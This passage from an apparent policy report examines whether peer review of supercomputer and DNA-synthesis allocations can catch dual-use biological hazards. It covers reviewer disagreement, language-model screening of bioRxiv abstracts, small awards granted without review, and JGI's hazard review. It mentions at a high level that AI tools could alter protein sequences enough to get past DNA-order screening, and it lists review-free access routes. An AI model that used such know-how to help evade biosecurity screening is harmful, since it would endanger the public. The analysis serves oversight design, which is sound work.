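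This evidence applies fairly directly to EuroHPC JU's AI calls, where experts from the same field judge similar work. But most conference flags concern issues other than dual-use research, such as privacy, fairness, copyright and plagiarism, and reviewers may notice a missing consent form more easily than a model that could help someone design a virus. The conferences also had the advantage of requiring reviewers to answer the question, which computing programmes do not do. Even so, *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) acknowledges that ordinary reviewers will fail to flag some papers that need closer ethics review.

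### How far reviewers agree with one another

Reviewers disagree a great deal even about scientific quality, which they are asked to judge. The closest comparison is with telescopes, because observatories also use peer review to allocate scarce time on expensive machines. Patat (2018), in *Peer-review under review*, analysed about 15,000 proposals to the European Southern Observatory. Of the proposals one referee ranked in the top quarter, a second referee on average put only about a third there too, compared with the 25 percent expected by chance. Adding referees improves agreement, and Patat estimates that two panels of six would agree on about 55 percent of the top quarter.

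Discussion has a limited effect on reviewers' judgements. Carpenter and Corvillón (2026), in *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA*, studied more than 160,000 reviews of proposals for a large radio telescope in Chile. Individual reviewers ranked the same proposal very differently, and panel meetings only partly reduced the spread. The observatory has since replaced most panels with a system in which applicants review one another's proposals. Reviewers can read each other's anonymous comments before they finish, but they changed only 6.5 percent of their rankings after doing so. A single written warning might therefore have little influence on the other reviewers.

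Grant reviewers show similar disagreement. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) reports typical correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 between reviewers' scores, where 1 is perfect agreement. In an experiment that replicated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health, 43 reviewers showed no agreement about the quality of the same 25 applications.

That result should be read with some caution, because reliability measures can drop to zero when all the applications are of similar quality, as *Enhancing Psychometric Analysis with Interactive SIA Modules* (2024) explains. But another experiment, with 412 scientists and 48 applications to the same agency, found low agreement even though only half of the applications had won funding.

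Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed Norwegian data on 134,991 reviews at four funders. The data are particularly relevant to EuroHPC JU because three of the funders have, since 2019, used the criteria of excellence, impact and implementation, which are almost the same as EuroHPC JU's. Average reliability ranged from 0.50 to 0.65, where 1 would mean that all the variation in scores came from differences between the applications. Reviewers chosen for their subject expertise disagreed slightly more than general panel members did.

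Agreement among reviewers is often low, but not always. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found high agreement among the experts, usually three per proposal, who judged applications to a large EU fellowship and training programme.

Disagreement about merit is only indirect evidence about hazards. A screen can work even if only one reviewer notices a danger, provided that someone takes that reviewer seriously. If each reviewer independently had a one-in-five chance of noticing a hazard, at least one of two reviewers would notice about a third of hazards, and at least one of three would notice about half. Hesselberg and colleagues point out that very high agreement could mean that reviewers are too alike to catch what the others miss, which is a concern for a panel of computational scientists with similar training.

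A test with planted errors comes closer to measuring whether reviewers would recognise a hazard. A medical journal gave 607 reviewers reports of clinical trials to which researchers had added nine major errors. The reviewers found 2.6 on average, according to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*. Reviewers are supposed to look for flaws like these, and they could be even more likely to miss a danger in otherwise sound research.

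People who know about biological risks can also disagree about them. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, which makes DNA to order, told the National Academies workshop that his company and Microsoft had tested the software DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders, and found that AI tools could alter protein sequences enough to get past some of it. The reviewers they consulted about publishing this had widely different opinions, depending on their tolerance for risk. Diggans said the most cautious reviewers can have outsized influence in such cases because authors keep removing details until everyone is satisfied.

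EvolutionaryScale's outside experts agreed fairly easily about its protein model. Sofroniew thought this might be because the company had asked them to focus on concrete, immediate risks. A computing programme that asked its reviewers a similarly specific question might also get more consistent answers. Hesselberg and colleagues recommend clearer criteria and more structured forms, though they expect only modest improvements.

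### Screening research texts with language models

A language model could check every proposal for signs of a hazard, including the small requests that no scientist reviews. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried this on papers from bioRxiv, a website where biologists post their work before journals review it.

Sharma and colleagues collected 52,713 papers from 2024 and 2025 and used only the titles and abstracts. A keyword search for dangerous agents, laboratory techniques and policy terms narrowed these to 2,361. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, then scored the most recent 1,000 from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria, based mainly on US and international lists of dual-use concerns. It scored each paper three times, with the criteria in a different order each time. The researchers flagged the 232 papers that averaged at least 3 on any criterion.

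Describing the study as a screening of 52,000 papers therefore makes it sound much larger than it was. If the model had flagged the remaining keyword matches at the same rate, it would have flagged about 550 papers in total, or 1 percent of the collection.

Sharma and colleagues checked the scores with two control groups of 500 papers each. The keyword-matched papers averaged 1.16 across all the criteria, compared with 0.02 for biology papers that the keyword search had excluded and 0.001 for papers from a site that mainly covers physics, mathematics and computer science. This shows that the method can distinguish papers about dangerous biology from papers about something else, but not whether it can tell a dangerous virus study from a harmless one, which is the harder and more useful task.

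The study also measured how consistent GPT-4.1's scores were when it repeated the task. Eight of the 17 criteria reached the usual minimum for tentative conclusions, and none reached the standard for reliable ones. A second model, gpt-oss-120b, gave the same keyword-matched papers an average score of 0.19, about a sixth of GPT-4.1's average. Several criteria have different names in the study's charts and its table of reliability scores, which makes it hard to tell what some of the results measure.

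Most importantly, Sharma and colleagues did not have experts check the flags on a large scale, so nobody knows how many of the 232 papers were really concerning or how many concerning papers the method missed. They acknowledge this and describe the scores as algorithmic consensus, not definitive judgements of risk.

One flagged paper investigated how coronaviruses spread from bats to other species. Its abstract contained technical details about suppressing immune responses and infecting new hosts, although the research was meant to protect public health. The hypothetical virus model would probably be flagged for similar reasons.

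The table compares how often the different methods have flagged research.

| Texts | Number | Flagged | Share | What the flags covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Society for Microbiology manuscripts, after 2003 | 16,000 | 3 | 0.02% | Biosecurity |
| Nature Publishing Group biology submissions, 2005–2008 | 74,000 | 28 | 0.04% | Dual-use potential |
| NeurIPS submissions, 2021 | 9,122 | 265 | 2.9% | Any ethical concern |
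| ICLR submissions, 2021–2026 | 47,893 | 2,498 | 5.2% | Any ethical concern |
| Keyword-matched bioRxiv papers, 2024–2025 | 1,000 | 232 | 23% | Dual-use criteria, scored by a language model |

Even the estimated 1 percent for all the bioRxiv papers is about 25 times Nature Publishing Group's rate. Human reviewers may have missed many papers, but much of the gap probably comes from the language model's lower threshold, since it screened for relevant technical detail and not for whether publication would be dangerous.

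A computing programme could give a language model more information than an abstract, such as the training data and planned outputs, and newer models might do better than GPT-4.1. A keyword search would miss proposals that never name a pathogen, such as one for Ekins's drug-design software or a general model of DNA. A programme could test a language model by having specialists label a set of real proposals and comparing the model's flags with theirs, although disagreement among the specialists would limit the test's precision.

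### What a reviewer gains and loses by speaking up

A panel member who does recognise that the virus group's list of variants could help an attacker may well feel obliged to say so. In Greene and colleagues' survey, 93 percent of the participants asked about harm from published results agreed at least slightly that they had an unofficial responsibility to consider it in their own work. The National Research Council's *A Survey of Attitudes and Actions on Dual Use Research* (2009) also suggests considerable support among US life scientists for oversight that scientists develop and run themselves.

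Reviewers gain little professionally by reporting a concern. ACCESS reviewers are volunteers, and a careful warning takes longer to write than a comment about the number of simulations. The reviewer may have to read about an unfamiliar subject and then defend the concern to colleagues who think the project is excellent. If the concern is mistaken, the reviewer has delayed useful research, such as work on a vaccine, and may look alarmist.

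Only seven participants in Greene and colleagues' survey thought that career pressures encouraged scientists to consider any of the risks, and most thought the pressures discouraged it. The question was about scientists' own research, but scientists who have learned not to dwell on misuse in their own work are unlikely to start when reviewing someone else's proposal.

Scoring makes hazards harder to report, because INCITE and EuroHPC JU reward novelty. If a proposed virus model covered more variants than any earlier one, the reviewer would have to praise that coverage as novel and also criticise it as hazardous.

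A reviewer who does similar research has another reason to hesitate to report a hazard. A virologist on the ACCESS committee, for example, might plan to request time for a similar model. If the panel decided that the virus group needed special scrutiny, the virologist's request might need it too. A rival, on the other hand, could exaggerate a danger to slow a competitor down. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* warns that extra ethics checks can be open to abuse and can delay decisions. Programme staff therefore have some reason to be wary of one reviewer's warning, even if it is sincere.

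The timing of the review favours reporting a hazard, because a computing panel reads the proposal at the design stage, when risks are easier to deal with. Participants in a study by Greene and colleagues rated the burden of dealing with risks from published results at 2.4 out of 5 during research design and 3.3 during writing and publication.

### Who could act on the concern

INCITE's peer review is anonymous, which makes it easier for a worried reviewer to criticise a powerful scientist. But applicants receive the written reports, and if only a few people in the field work on pandemic risks, applicants might guess who raised the concern. A detailed warning could also show applicants, and anyone they shared the report with, how to misuse the results.

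INCITE requires panel members to sign conflict-of-interest forms. Members with a conflict may not review or rate the proposal and must leave the discussion of it. This sensibly guards against favouritism and rivalry, but it can exclude the people who best understand the danger. For example, a virologist who recently worked with the applicants might know that their methods would transfer easily to a deadlier virus, but would have to stay out of the discussion.

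ACCESS restricts who may see a request, so a reviewer could not simply send it to a biosafety officer at their own university for informal advice. The reviewer would first have to persuade ACCESS's staff to seek comments from a different kind of expert.

NeurIPS had a clear process for handling ethical concerns. When a paper was flagged, ethics reviewers joined its discussion, and the organisers referred the most serious cases to the conference's chairs. In 2021 the chairs accepted eight papers on condition that the authors made changes, and all eight eventually passed. They rejected one paper on ethical grounds because its authors could not realistically make the necessary changes in time.

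The programmes' published review procedures do not explain how a reviewer should report a security concern or who must respond to it. A reviewer would probably start with the programme's manager or the panel's chair, who would have to judge what to do next. INCITE's awards committee could impose a condition or turn a project down, and ACCESS's staff and EuroHPC JU's Governing Board also have a say before an award is made.

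Rejection alone may not change the research either. Nishi and colleagues compared 446 papers that were rejected or withdrawn after ICLR flagged them with later public versions of the same papers. In 217, the authors had made no visible change in response to the concern, and in another 153 they had mainly changed the wording. Only 76, or 17 percent, showed changes to the relevant methods or procedures. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after rejection.

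The study could not count projects that researchers abandoned because of a flag, so it may underestimate the effect. Computing reviewers have more leverage than conference reviewers in one way, because a team without a machine may be unable to do the work. But a rejected team can try another programme or rent commercial computers, and the next reviewers may never hear of the concern. Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors confidentially disclose earlier flags when they resubmit a paper. Computing programmes could ask applicants for the same information.

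### The case for relying on ordinary reviewers

Merit reviewers have some advantages over security specialists. They know what is already possible in the field, so they can judge whether a proposed model would be a real advance or a small addition to published tools. A biosecurity expert with no background in machine learning might worry about a model that has little chance of working, or underestimate one that is likely to work.

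Allocation reviewers may also read more closely than reviewers elsewhere. Referees at the European Southern Observatory each graded a median of 70 proposals in about four weeks, while XSEDE tried to give each reviewer no more than ten requests. A scientist who spends hours checking whether a virus research group needs every calculation has time to consider what the results are for. INCITE's panels discuss every proposal in person, which gives a reviewer's concern a better hearing than it would get as a written comment.

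Reviewers also agree more often about weak proposals than about strong ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether a weaker application deserved funding in 81 to 82 percent of cases, compared with 33 to 35 percent for top-scoring applications. If a panel treated a hazard as a serious weakness, its members might agree quickly. But the current criteria contain no instruction to do so, and a dangerous project with excellent science would be among the proposals on which reviewers agree least.

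Reviewers can already raise possible harm under "impact" or in comments on the research plan, but a separate question lets them do so without marking down good science. In at least one of the ICLR cases that Nishi and colleagues read, the reviewer who stressed the ethical problem gave the paper a 6, while reviewers who had not flagged it gave it a 4 or 5. If the form had asked only for quality scores, that reviewer would have appeared to support the paper most.

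There is no known public case of a merit reviewer at INCITE, ACCESS, PRACE or EuroHPC JU stopping or changing a project because of possible misuse. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, because the programmes do not publish their reviewers' reports and a panel could have privately talked a team out of a dangerous calculation. The nearest documented examples are the handful of applications flagged at the Wellcome Trust, a funder that had decided to look for misuse.

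## Which projects a review can miss, and how many flags would be false

Merit review can miss hazardous projects because many requests for computing time never reach a reviewer. Computing programmes deliberately make small requests quick, and staff often approve them without consulting an outside scientist. Large requests do reach reviewers, but dangerous projects are probably so rare that most flagged projects would be harmless.

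### Time awarded without scientific review

ACCESS's two lowest tiers, Explore and Discover, get only a "confirmation of eligibility and suitability of requested resources", according to its *Project Types*. An Explore project can receive up to 400,000 credits based on an abstract, and a Discover project up to 1,500,000 based on one page. One credit is worth about one core-hour, according to ACCESS's *Credit Exchange and Calculator*. An Explore project could therefore use about 3,100 node-hours on a machine with 128 cores per node. GPU time uses more credits.

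New applicants usually get approval within a day, according to ACCESS's slides in *2024 NSF CSSI-Cybertraining-SCIPE PI Meeting August 12 to 13, 2024, Charlotte, NC* (2025). If a merit-reviewed grant supports the project, the award can last as long as the grant, so a single abstract might cover five years of work.

Most of ACCESS's computing still goes through a panel, which reviews requests to Maximize, the largest tier. *Overview of ACCESS allocated cyberinfrastructure usage* (White, DeLeon and colleagues, 2024) found that Maximize accounted for most of the computing awarded in the programme's first 16 months, but that the amount allocated through Explore and Discover together grew by about 4.8 million credits every month.

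The directors of the two American leadership computing centres control up to 10 percent of the time on their machines. They accept requests all year and judge them on "strategic impact and feasibility", according to INCITE. Frontier has more than 9,000 nodes, so 10 percent of a year is nearly 8 million node-hours. Some of this time goes to preparing INCITE proposals, but teams also use it for research, as Ramanathan's group did on Frontier.

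EuroHPC JU has four routes that require only a technical check. The table lists them beside the American routes, with the EuroHPC sizes taken from the National Competence Centre in HPC's guide.

| Route | Size of award | Basis for the decision | Time to decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACCESS Explore | Up to 400,000 credits | Eligibility and suitable machines | Usually within two weeks, often a day |
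| ACCESS Discover | Up to 1,500,000 credits | Eligibility and suitable machines | Usually within two weeks |
| Director's discretionary | Up to 10% of the machine for all projects together | Strategic impact and feasibility | Requests accepted all year |
| EuroHPC Benchmark | 200–2,500 node-hours | Technical feasibility | Two to three weeks |
| EuroHPC Development | 800–4,500 node-hours | Technical feasibility | Two to three weeks |
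| EuroHPC Playground | 5,000 GPU-hours | Eligibility and technical feasibility | At most two working days |
| EuroHPC Fast Lane | 10,000–50,000 GPU-hours | Technical feasibility | Four working days |

Playground access is for small companies and new users, who submit a brief application. It has "no competitive selection process", according to EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025). The next larger allocation, described in EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories*, is for companies that already know how to use a supercomputer.

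These awards are small by supercomputing standards but large enough for many biological models. On Nvidia A100 chips, which Italy's Leonardo uses, 5,000 GPU-hours would provide about 1.7 × 10²¹ operations if training ran at 30 percent of the chips' top speed. The GenSLMs team reported about the same amount for its virus models. The largest Fast Lane award would provide ten times as much, which is a sixth of the 10²³ operations at which the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security recommended extra scrutiny.

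Companies can also get up to 2.4 million GPU-hours through Large Scale access, or about 8 × 10²³ operations on the same assumptions. An industrial innovation group judges these requests on innovation and impact within two weeks of the cut-off date.

Some larger European projects also skip evaluation. Under EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025), applications from EU-funded research projects to the AI for Science route are "passed without further evaluation" and get priority. A team with a Horizon Europe grant will at least have answered that programme's questions about misuse, though perhaps before it knew what computations it would run.

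EuroHPC JU's Governing Board can also grant time without a call for proposals, though EuroHPC JU's 2021 policy limited this to a "small percentage" of access time. In November 2026 the board endorsed the selection of Destination Earth, an EU project that simulates the planet's climate and weather, to receive time in 2027 and 2028, according to EuroHPC JU's list of decisions. Destination Earth poses little security risk, and a project of this kind gets more political attention than an ordinary proposal.

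A review can also miss research done through science gateways, websites that let people run particular scientific programs on a supercomputer without their own allocation. The gateway's operators apply for the time, and all their users' jobs run under one shared account. A reviewer who approves a protein-modelling gateway therefore doesn't know which proteins its users will submit. White and colleagues counted 35,185 gateway users, about three times the number who ran jobs directly, though some people may have been counted more than once and 13 of the 25 gateways gave no information about their users. Biology projects accounted for 93 percent of gateway jobs. However, gateways used only 3 percent of the computing, and users can run only the programs a gateway offers.

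There are good reasons to keep review light on these routes. *FAIR-Compute* (2026), a set of recommendations for British research computing, says the main administrative bottleneck is manual peer review, not hardware. Operators described allocation reviews that took 60 to 100 person-hours. *FAIR-Compute* argues that heavy review shuts out early-career researchers and people in fields new to supercomputing. It recommends a rapid route for small requests, with centres monitoring the projects instead of reviewing them in advance. If other programmes follow this advice, the share of projects that no scientist reads will grow.

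### Three kinds of applicant

Even when someone does read a proposal, what it reveals depends on why the applicant has not dealt with the hazard.

A careless applicant has a project with a visible hazard and has given no thought to handling it. The proposal might state that a model will predict which mutations help a virus escape immunity, and that the team will put everything online. Reviewers are most likely to spot the hazard with this kind of applicant, because the proposal describes it openly. But the proposal has to be long enough to include those details. In an abstract for Explore, the hypothetical virus group could honestly write that it will train language models on public genomes to study how respiratory viruses evolve, in support of vaccine research. ACCESS's staff could tell from this that the group needs GPUs, but not how many variants it will rank or that it plans to publish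 the list.

Other applicants see no hazard. Ekins and his colleagues saw none until a Swiss laboratory asked them about misuse. Such applicants write honestly, but they choose details that show the science is good, so they include any clue to the danger by accident. A reviewer might infer the danger from the training data or the planned outputs. But a proposal for a general-purpose tool may contain no clues, since one for a drug-design program describes drugs.

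Applicants write their own proposals, so a proposal is poor evidence against an applicant who is hiding a hazard. Better evidence would have to come from someone else, such as the funder, the applicant's institution, a colleague or the computing staff. INCITE assigns each project a consultant, typically with a doctorate, who handles only four or five projects and may come to know the work better than any panel member. But the consultant's job is to help the code run well, and a determined team could still mislead them.

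A hazard question on the application form would affect these applicants differently. The careless one would have to think about the hazard. The one who sees no hazard might sincerely answer no to a vague question about misuse, but could hardly do so if asked whether the model predicts immune escape. The concealer would lie, but if the lie were discovered, the programme would have a simple reason to end the award.

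Nobody knows how common each kind is. Most documented cases of risky computational work involve well-meaning scientists who published what they did, so a screen that caught only the first two kinds could still be worth having. Presenting it as protection against a malicious user would be a mistake.

### Changes after an award

Reviewers approve a plan, and research plans change. Reports from the team are the main way a programme finds out.

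ACCESS initially releases at most half of the credits available to an Explore, Discover or Accelerate project. To get the rest, the team submits a progress report of up to three pages on what it has done, how it used the machines and how it will finish. Under its policies, ACCESS explicitly asks about deviations from the plan only in renewals of the largest projects and in final reports. The team on a small project that never needs the second half of its credits could therefore change direction and not report it until the work is over.

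The European reporting requirement also comes late. In the 2024 AI call, the principal investigator had three months after the allocation ended to file a final report on the results (EuroHPC JU, 2024).

INCITE's quarterly reports and yearly renewals come sooner. INCITE has declined some renewals, often because the project's scope had changed so much that it no longer met the programme's criteria or because the team had made too little progress. One-year awards have no renewal, so that check doesn't apply to them.

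The people on a project can change, as well as its plans. INCITE's manager must approve a new principal investigator, after an explanation of the reason for the change and its likely effect on the project. The principal investigator approves additional users, although the centre still runs its own access checks.

Even a quarterly report may come too late. Training the GenSLMs models took the equivalent of about 1,000 node-hours on Frontier, which 1,000 nodes could in principle supply in one hour. A team with a large allocation could add a run of that size and report it honestly two months later, when the model might already be public.

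Computing centres could instead monitor the jobs they run. White and colleagues examined records of which programs ran on ACCESS machines and found rapid growth in Python jobs on GPUs. They attributed this growth to AI, probably correctly. An administrator could not tell from such records whether a model was trained on data about viruses or rainfall, and would need to look at the data or ask the team.

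### What a second or third reviewer adds

A programme could try to catch more hazards in the proposals that get a full review by adding reviewers. If each reviewer independently has a chance *p* of noticing a hazard, the chance that at least one of *n* reviewers notices it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With the same illustrative one-in-five chance as before, two reviewers would catch 1 − 0.8², or 36 percent of hazards, and three would catch 49 percent.

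The two experts who review a proposal in EuroHPC JU's 2024 AI call, or the three at INCITE, are likely to have similar training, so assuming that their judgments are independent overstates how many dual-use projects they would catch.

Shared blind spots can greatly reduce the benefit of adding reviewers. If half of all hazards are invisible to everyone on the panel, and each reviewer has a 40 percent chance of noticing each of the others, then each reviewer still notices 20 percent overall, but two together catch only 32 percent and three only 39 percent. The last column of the table assumes that three-quarters of hazards are invisible and that each reviewer has an 80 percent chance of noticing each of the others.

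| Reviewers | Independent | Half of hazards invisible to all | Three-quarters invisible to all |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Two | 36% | 32% | 24% |
| Three | 49% | 39% | 25% |

In the last case a hundred reviewers of the same kind could not get past 25 percent. One person with different training might.

Extra reviewers also raise more false alarms. If each wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless projects, again independently, at least one of three reviewers will flag about 14 percent of them. A programme could cut this to under 1 percent by acting only when at least two reviewers agree, but it would then catch just 10 percent of hazards, even if the reviewers had no shared blind spots. That would be a poor choice, especially since most flags at machine-learning conferences came from a single reviewer.

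### How many flags would be false

Suppose a programme receives 1,000 proposals, of which 2 are hazardous. For comparison, ACCESS handled nearly 1,200 project requests in its first year, with 99 volunteer reviewers. Suppose also that the review has a sensitivity of 50 percent, roughly what three independent reviewers achieved above, and a false-positive rate of 5 percent. These assumed figures are illustrative, and no one has measured the real ones.

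On average, the review would flag 1 of the 2 hazardous projects and 5 percent of the 998 harmless ones, or about 50. Of the roughly 51 flagged projects, only 1, or 2 percent, would be hazardous.

Passing the review would also be weak evidence that a project is safe. Of the roughly 949 projects that passed, 1 would be hazardous, so passing would only halve a project's already tiny chance of being hazardous.

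A programme could send all 51 projects to specialists for a second look, since it could not reasonably refuse them all to stop one. If the specialists recognise 90 percent of the hazardous projects and wrongly flag 5 percent of the harmless ones, they would flag 0.9 hazardous projects and 2.5 harmless ones on average. That leaves 3 or 4 projects, about a quarter of them hazardous, which is few enough to discuss each one with its applicants.

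The second stage lowers overall sensitivity from 50 percent to 45 percent (0.5 × 0.9), because specialists can wrongly clear a hazardous project that the first stage flagged but cannot recover one that it missed.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Illustrative case, per 1,000 proposals | Flagged | Truly hazardous | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hazardous, 50% sensitivity, 5% false positives | 51 | 1 | 2% |
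| The same, with 100% sensitivity | 52 | 2 | 4% |
| The same, with 1% false positives | 11 | 1 | 9% |
| The same, with 20 hazardous projects | 59 | 10 | 17% |
| The first case, followed by specialists | 3.4 | 0.9 | 27% |

Even if the review caught every dual-use project, 96 percent of its flags would be false. There are so many harmless projects that the false-positive rate affects how likely a flag is to be correct far more than sensitivity does.

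If specialists are available, though, the first stage can flag more proposals. If it caught 80 percent of hazardous projects and wrongly flagged 15 percent of harmless ones, the specialists would receive about 151 proposals instead of 51 and keep about 9 flagged. Overall sensitivity would rise to 72 percent. At two hours a proposal, the specialists' work would increase from about 100 hours to 300, and another 100 teams would have to wait for their review. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the additional hazardous projects caught could have done, which these figures don't measure.

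These percentages apply only to reviewed projects. If one of the two hazardous projects arrived as an Explore request or used a director's discretionary time, it would bypass the original two-stage screen, and the share of all hazardous projects that the screen caught would fall from 45 percent to about 23 percent.

A single programme would also struggle to learn from experience. At the rates in the first case, INCITE's reviewers would flag about seven of their roughly 143 proposals a year. Over seven years, about one flag would be correct and about 50 would be false. Reviewers might well stop taking the question seriously before they made a correct flag, and INCITE couldn't tell from one correct flag whether its review was catching half of the hazardous projects or a tenth.

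## Shared facilities and grant schemes that review hazards separately

Some institutions that allocate scarce research resources have scientists judge a proposal's scientific merit, then have a second group consider its potential harms. The Joint Genome Institute (JGI), a US Department of Energy facility at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, is the closest comparison to a supercomputing centre. It awards its services by peer review, and since about 2014 it has separately reviewed the hazards of projects that order synthetic DNA.

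### How JGI awards synthetic DNA

The Joint Genome Institute (JGI) started its DNA synthesis programme in 2012 (Blaby and Cheng, 2020, *Building a custom high-throughput platform at the Joint Genome Institute*). Researchers tell JGI which genetic sequences they want, and JGI buys the fragments from commercial suppliers, assembles them and sends back the finished DNA. Under JGI's *CSP FY27 Functional Genomics Call* (2026), one team can request 100,000 to 500,000 base pairs (the letters of DNA), and a consortium of at least three institutions can request up to 1.5 million. Like most public computing time, the service is free to users and comes with no funding.

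JGI's scientific review resembles INCITE's. Staff check that the work is feasible, and three scientists then score each proposal and write comments. Senior managers recommend awards based on the ranking and available capacity, and the Department of Energy gives final approval. The criteria cover scientific merit, relevance to the department's missions, the team's ability to use the results, the amount of resources and technical feasibility, but not misuse.

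### The second review

Proposals for synthetic DNA that pass the scientific review then go to different reviewers. According to JGI's guide for applicants, *Synthetic Biology Internal Review Process*, an administrator assigns at least three reviewers, who each read the full proposal, comment on it in an online system and vote either to approve it or to discuss it. If all vote to approve, the review ends. Otherwise they talk in person or by telephone and then approve the proposal, reject it or require changes.

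If the reviewers approve a proposal after a discussion, JGI's director must also approve it before work begins. The director can reject any proposal or demand further changes. The review should take no more than three weeks, though changes can add three weeks or more. JGI keeps an auditable record of each review.

One worried reviewer is enough to force a discussion, whereas in a system that averages scores, two enthusiastic colleagues could easily outweigh that reviewer. This difference matters because nearly every paper flagged for ethics at NeurIPS in 2021 was flagged by only one of its reviewers.

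JGI's *CSP FY2026 Functional Genomics Call* (2025) describes the reviewers as external. *Synthetic Biology Internal Review Process and Biosecurity Screening* (Hillson, 2015) listed both outside experts and staff of Berkeley Lab, which manages JGI, so "external" may mean only that the reviewers work outside JGI. Hillson also planned to add members of the public.

JGI told applicants in a 2020 webinar that its hazard review comes after peer review and before the Department of Energy's own check. The hazard reviewers therefore spend no time on proposals that peer review has rejected. They read every synthesis proposal that passes, so they can catch hazards that the merit reviewers missed. The drawback is that a hazard reviewer with doubts has to hold up a project that other scientists have just chosen as one of the best.

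### The statement and the seven questions

Applicants for synthetic DNA must write a statement of their project's broader implications, including its risks. JGI does not expect a full analysis of early-stage research, but it wants evidence that applicants have thought about the risks and plan to reduce them. It warns them not to write just "None" or "All research will be conducted in a safe manner according to Federal regulations". Reviewers will send such a statement back, which delays the applicants by at least three weeks.

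This gives even an uninterested applicant a reason to think about hazards, whereas under OLCF's weapons ban, investigators who say nothing face no delay.

JGI gives two examples of projects that need some thought. In one, a laboratory develops a strain of a plant pathogen that no longer triggers a response in the plant. In the other, a laboratory engineers a microbe to break down a wider range of plant material for fuel. JGI wants both applicants to consider accidental release, and the first to consider deliberate release as well.

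Applicants must also state explicitly whether their research would do any of seven things:

1. Show how to make a vaccine ineffective.
2. Create resistance to antibiotics or antiviral drugs.
3. Make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent.
4. Make a pathogen spread more easily.
5. Change which hosts a pathogen can infect.
6. Help a pathogen escape diagnosis or detection.
7. Help someone turn a biological agent or toxin into a weapon.

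The list closely follows one that a US National Research Council committee published in 2004, long before anyone trained a large model on genomes, but it still fits some computational work. The hypothetical virus group would probably have to answer yes to the first question, because its predictions would show which variants escape vaccine-induced immunity. The reviewers would then have that answer in mind when they read the group's plan to publish the predictions.

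The group could truthfully answer no to the fourth and fifth questions, which cover changes to an organism, because predicting how a mutation affects spread does not make any real virus spread. Only the first of these three questions covers knowledge. A computing programme that copied the list word for word would therefore miss some of the capabilities Pannu and colleagues describe. Like the federal policies, it would also miss nerve agents and projects on breaking encryption.

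### What the review changed

By November 2014 the reviewers had considered 25 proposals. They approved 13 unanimously and 6 after discussion, and required changes to the other 6. They had approved 3 of those 6 after revision, and the other 3 were still pending.

Twelve of the 25 proposals, or 48 percent, led to a discussion, about what we would expect if each of three reviewers independently asked to discuss one proposal in five. Journals and conferences flagged a far smaller share of submissions, between 0.02 and about 5 percent. The comparison is loose, because a vote to discuss is a much milder step than a formal flag and JGI's reviewers could ask for a discussion about any environmental or social issue. Still, it suggests that scientists will readily raise concerns when hazards are the purpose of the review and the form gives them a simple way to do so.

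Only 8 of the reviewers' first 97 comments concerned biosecurity (preventing deliberate misuse), compared with 21 on biosafety (preventing accidents) and 10 on the environment. Another 43 were general, and the rest were on social, ethical and legal issues. JGI's staff thought the reviewers might have felt more confident about biosafety and the environment than about other subjects. A computing programme's hazard panel could also say little about misuse if its members mainly knew about laboratory accidents.

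Hillson gave a slightly later count in March 2015, when 19 reviewers had made 143 comments on 34 proposals. His flowchart of the process includes rejection as a possible decision, but his chart of actual decisions has no category for it, so the reviewers had apparently not rejected any proposals.

This record does not show how much research became safer, because JGI has published the number of proposals that needed changes but not what the changes were. JGI sends back statements that lack detail, so some applicants may have rewritten a paragraph without changing the experiment, much as many ICLR authors changed only their wording.

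The lack of rejections is weak evidence too, because JGI turns away most of the riskiest subjects before any review. Its call for 2017 projects excluded organisms that cause disease in people or animals. Its 2027 call excludes human health and pharmaceuticals, along with plant diseases that have no connection to bioenergy or bioproducts. The virus group could not have applied. Even without those exclusions, if 2 proposals in 1,000 were hazardous, there would be only about a 7 percent chance that a set of 34 included at least one, so even a perfect review would probably have rejected nothing.

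More recent results are hard to find. In the conference poster abstract *The Joint Genome Institute's Synthetic Biology Internal Review Process* (2016), JGI promised updated statistics and lessons about the resources such a review needs, but gave no figures. Blaby and Cheng report that 41 synthesis projects began in 2019, but not how the hazard review affected them. If reviewers treated those projects as they treated the first 25, they would have discussed about 20 and required changes to about 10.

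### Whether the process still operates

JGI has kept the procedure almost unchanged. An earlier version of the guide, *Synthetic Biology Internal Review Process Investigator Guidelines*, also listed ethical, legal and social justice issues among the concerns. The current guide names only environmental, biosafety and biosecurity issues, and gives them as examples. The same seven questions appear in both versions and in *CSP DNA Synthesis*, JGI's call for 2019 and 2020.

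JGI's March 2026 call, which has a deadline of 29 January 2027, still offers synthesis but does not mention the hazard review. Other documents suggest that JGI has not dropped the review. The previous year's call described it in full, and a December 2025 application form for projects starting in October 2026 states that reviewers will "critically assess" applicants' answers and that missing information could jeopardise the proposal.

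### What it would cost at a computing centre

JGI does not seem to have published how much time its review takes. With three reviewers for each of 41 projects a year, and two hours per reviewer per proposal, the reading would take roughly 250 hours, plus time for discussion. The same review of INCITE's likely winners, about 75 projects a year, would take about 450 hours. This would add modestly to the work of INCITE's existing panels, although people with the right expertise may be hard to recruit.

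INCITE could probably fit another three weeks for a review like JGI's into its five-month round, but the six-week wait for the largest ACCESS requests would grow by half. The same review would defeat the purpose of the Explore tier, which is meant for quick requests.

JGI avoids that problem because it has no fast route for DNA synthesis. Its hazard review covers every synthesis proposal, including those from the Department of Energy's own bioenergy research centres, and teams must order at least 100,000 base pairs under the current call. But anyone who wants a single gene can buy it from a company, just as a team with a small model can rent a few GPUs.

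### Checking the DNA itself

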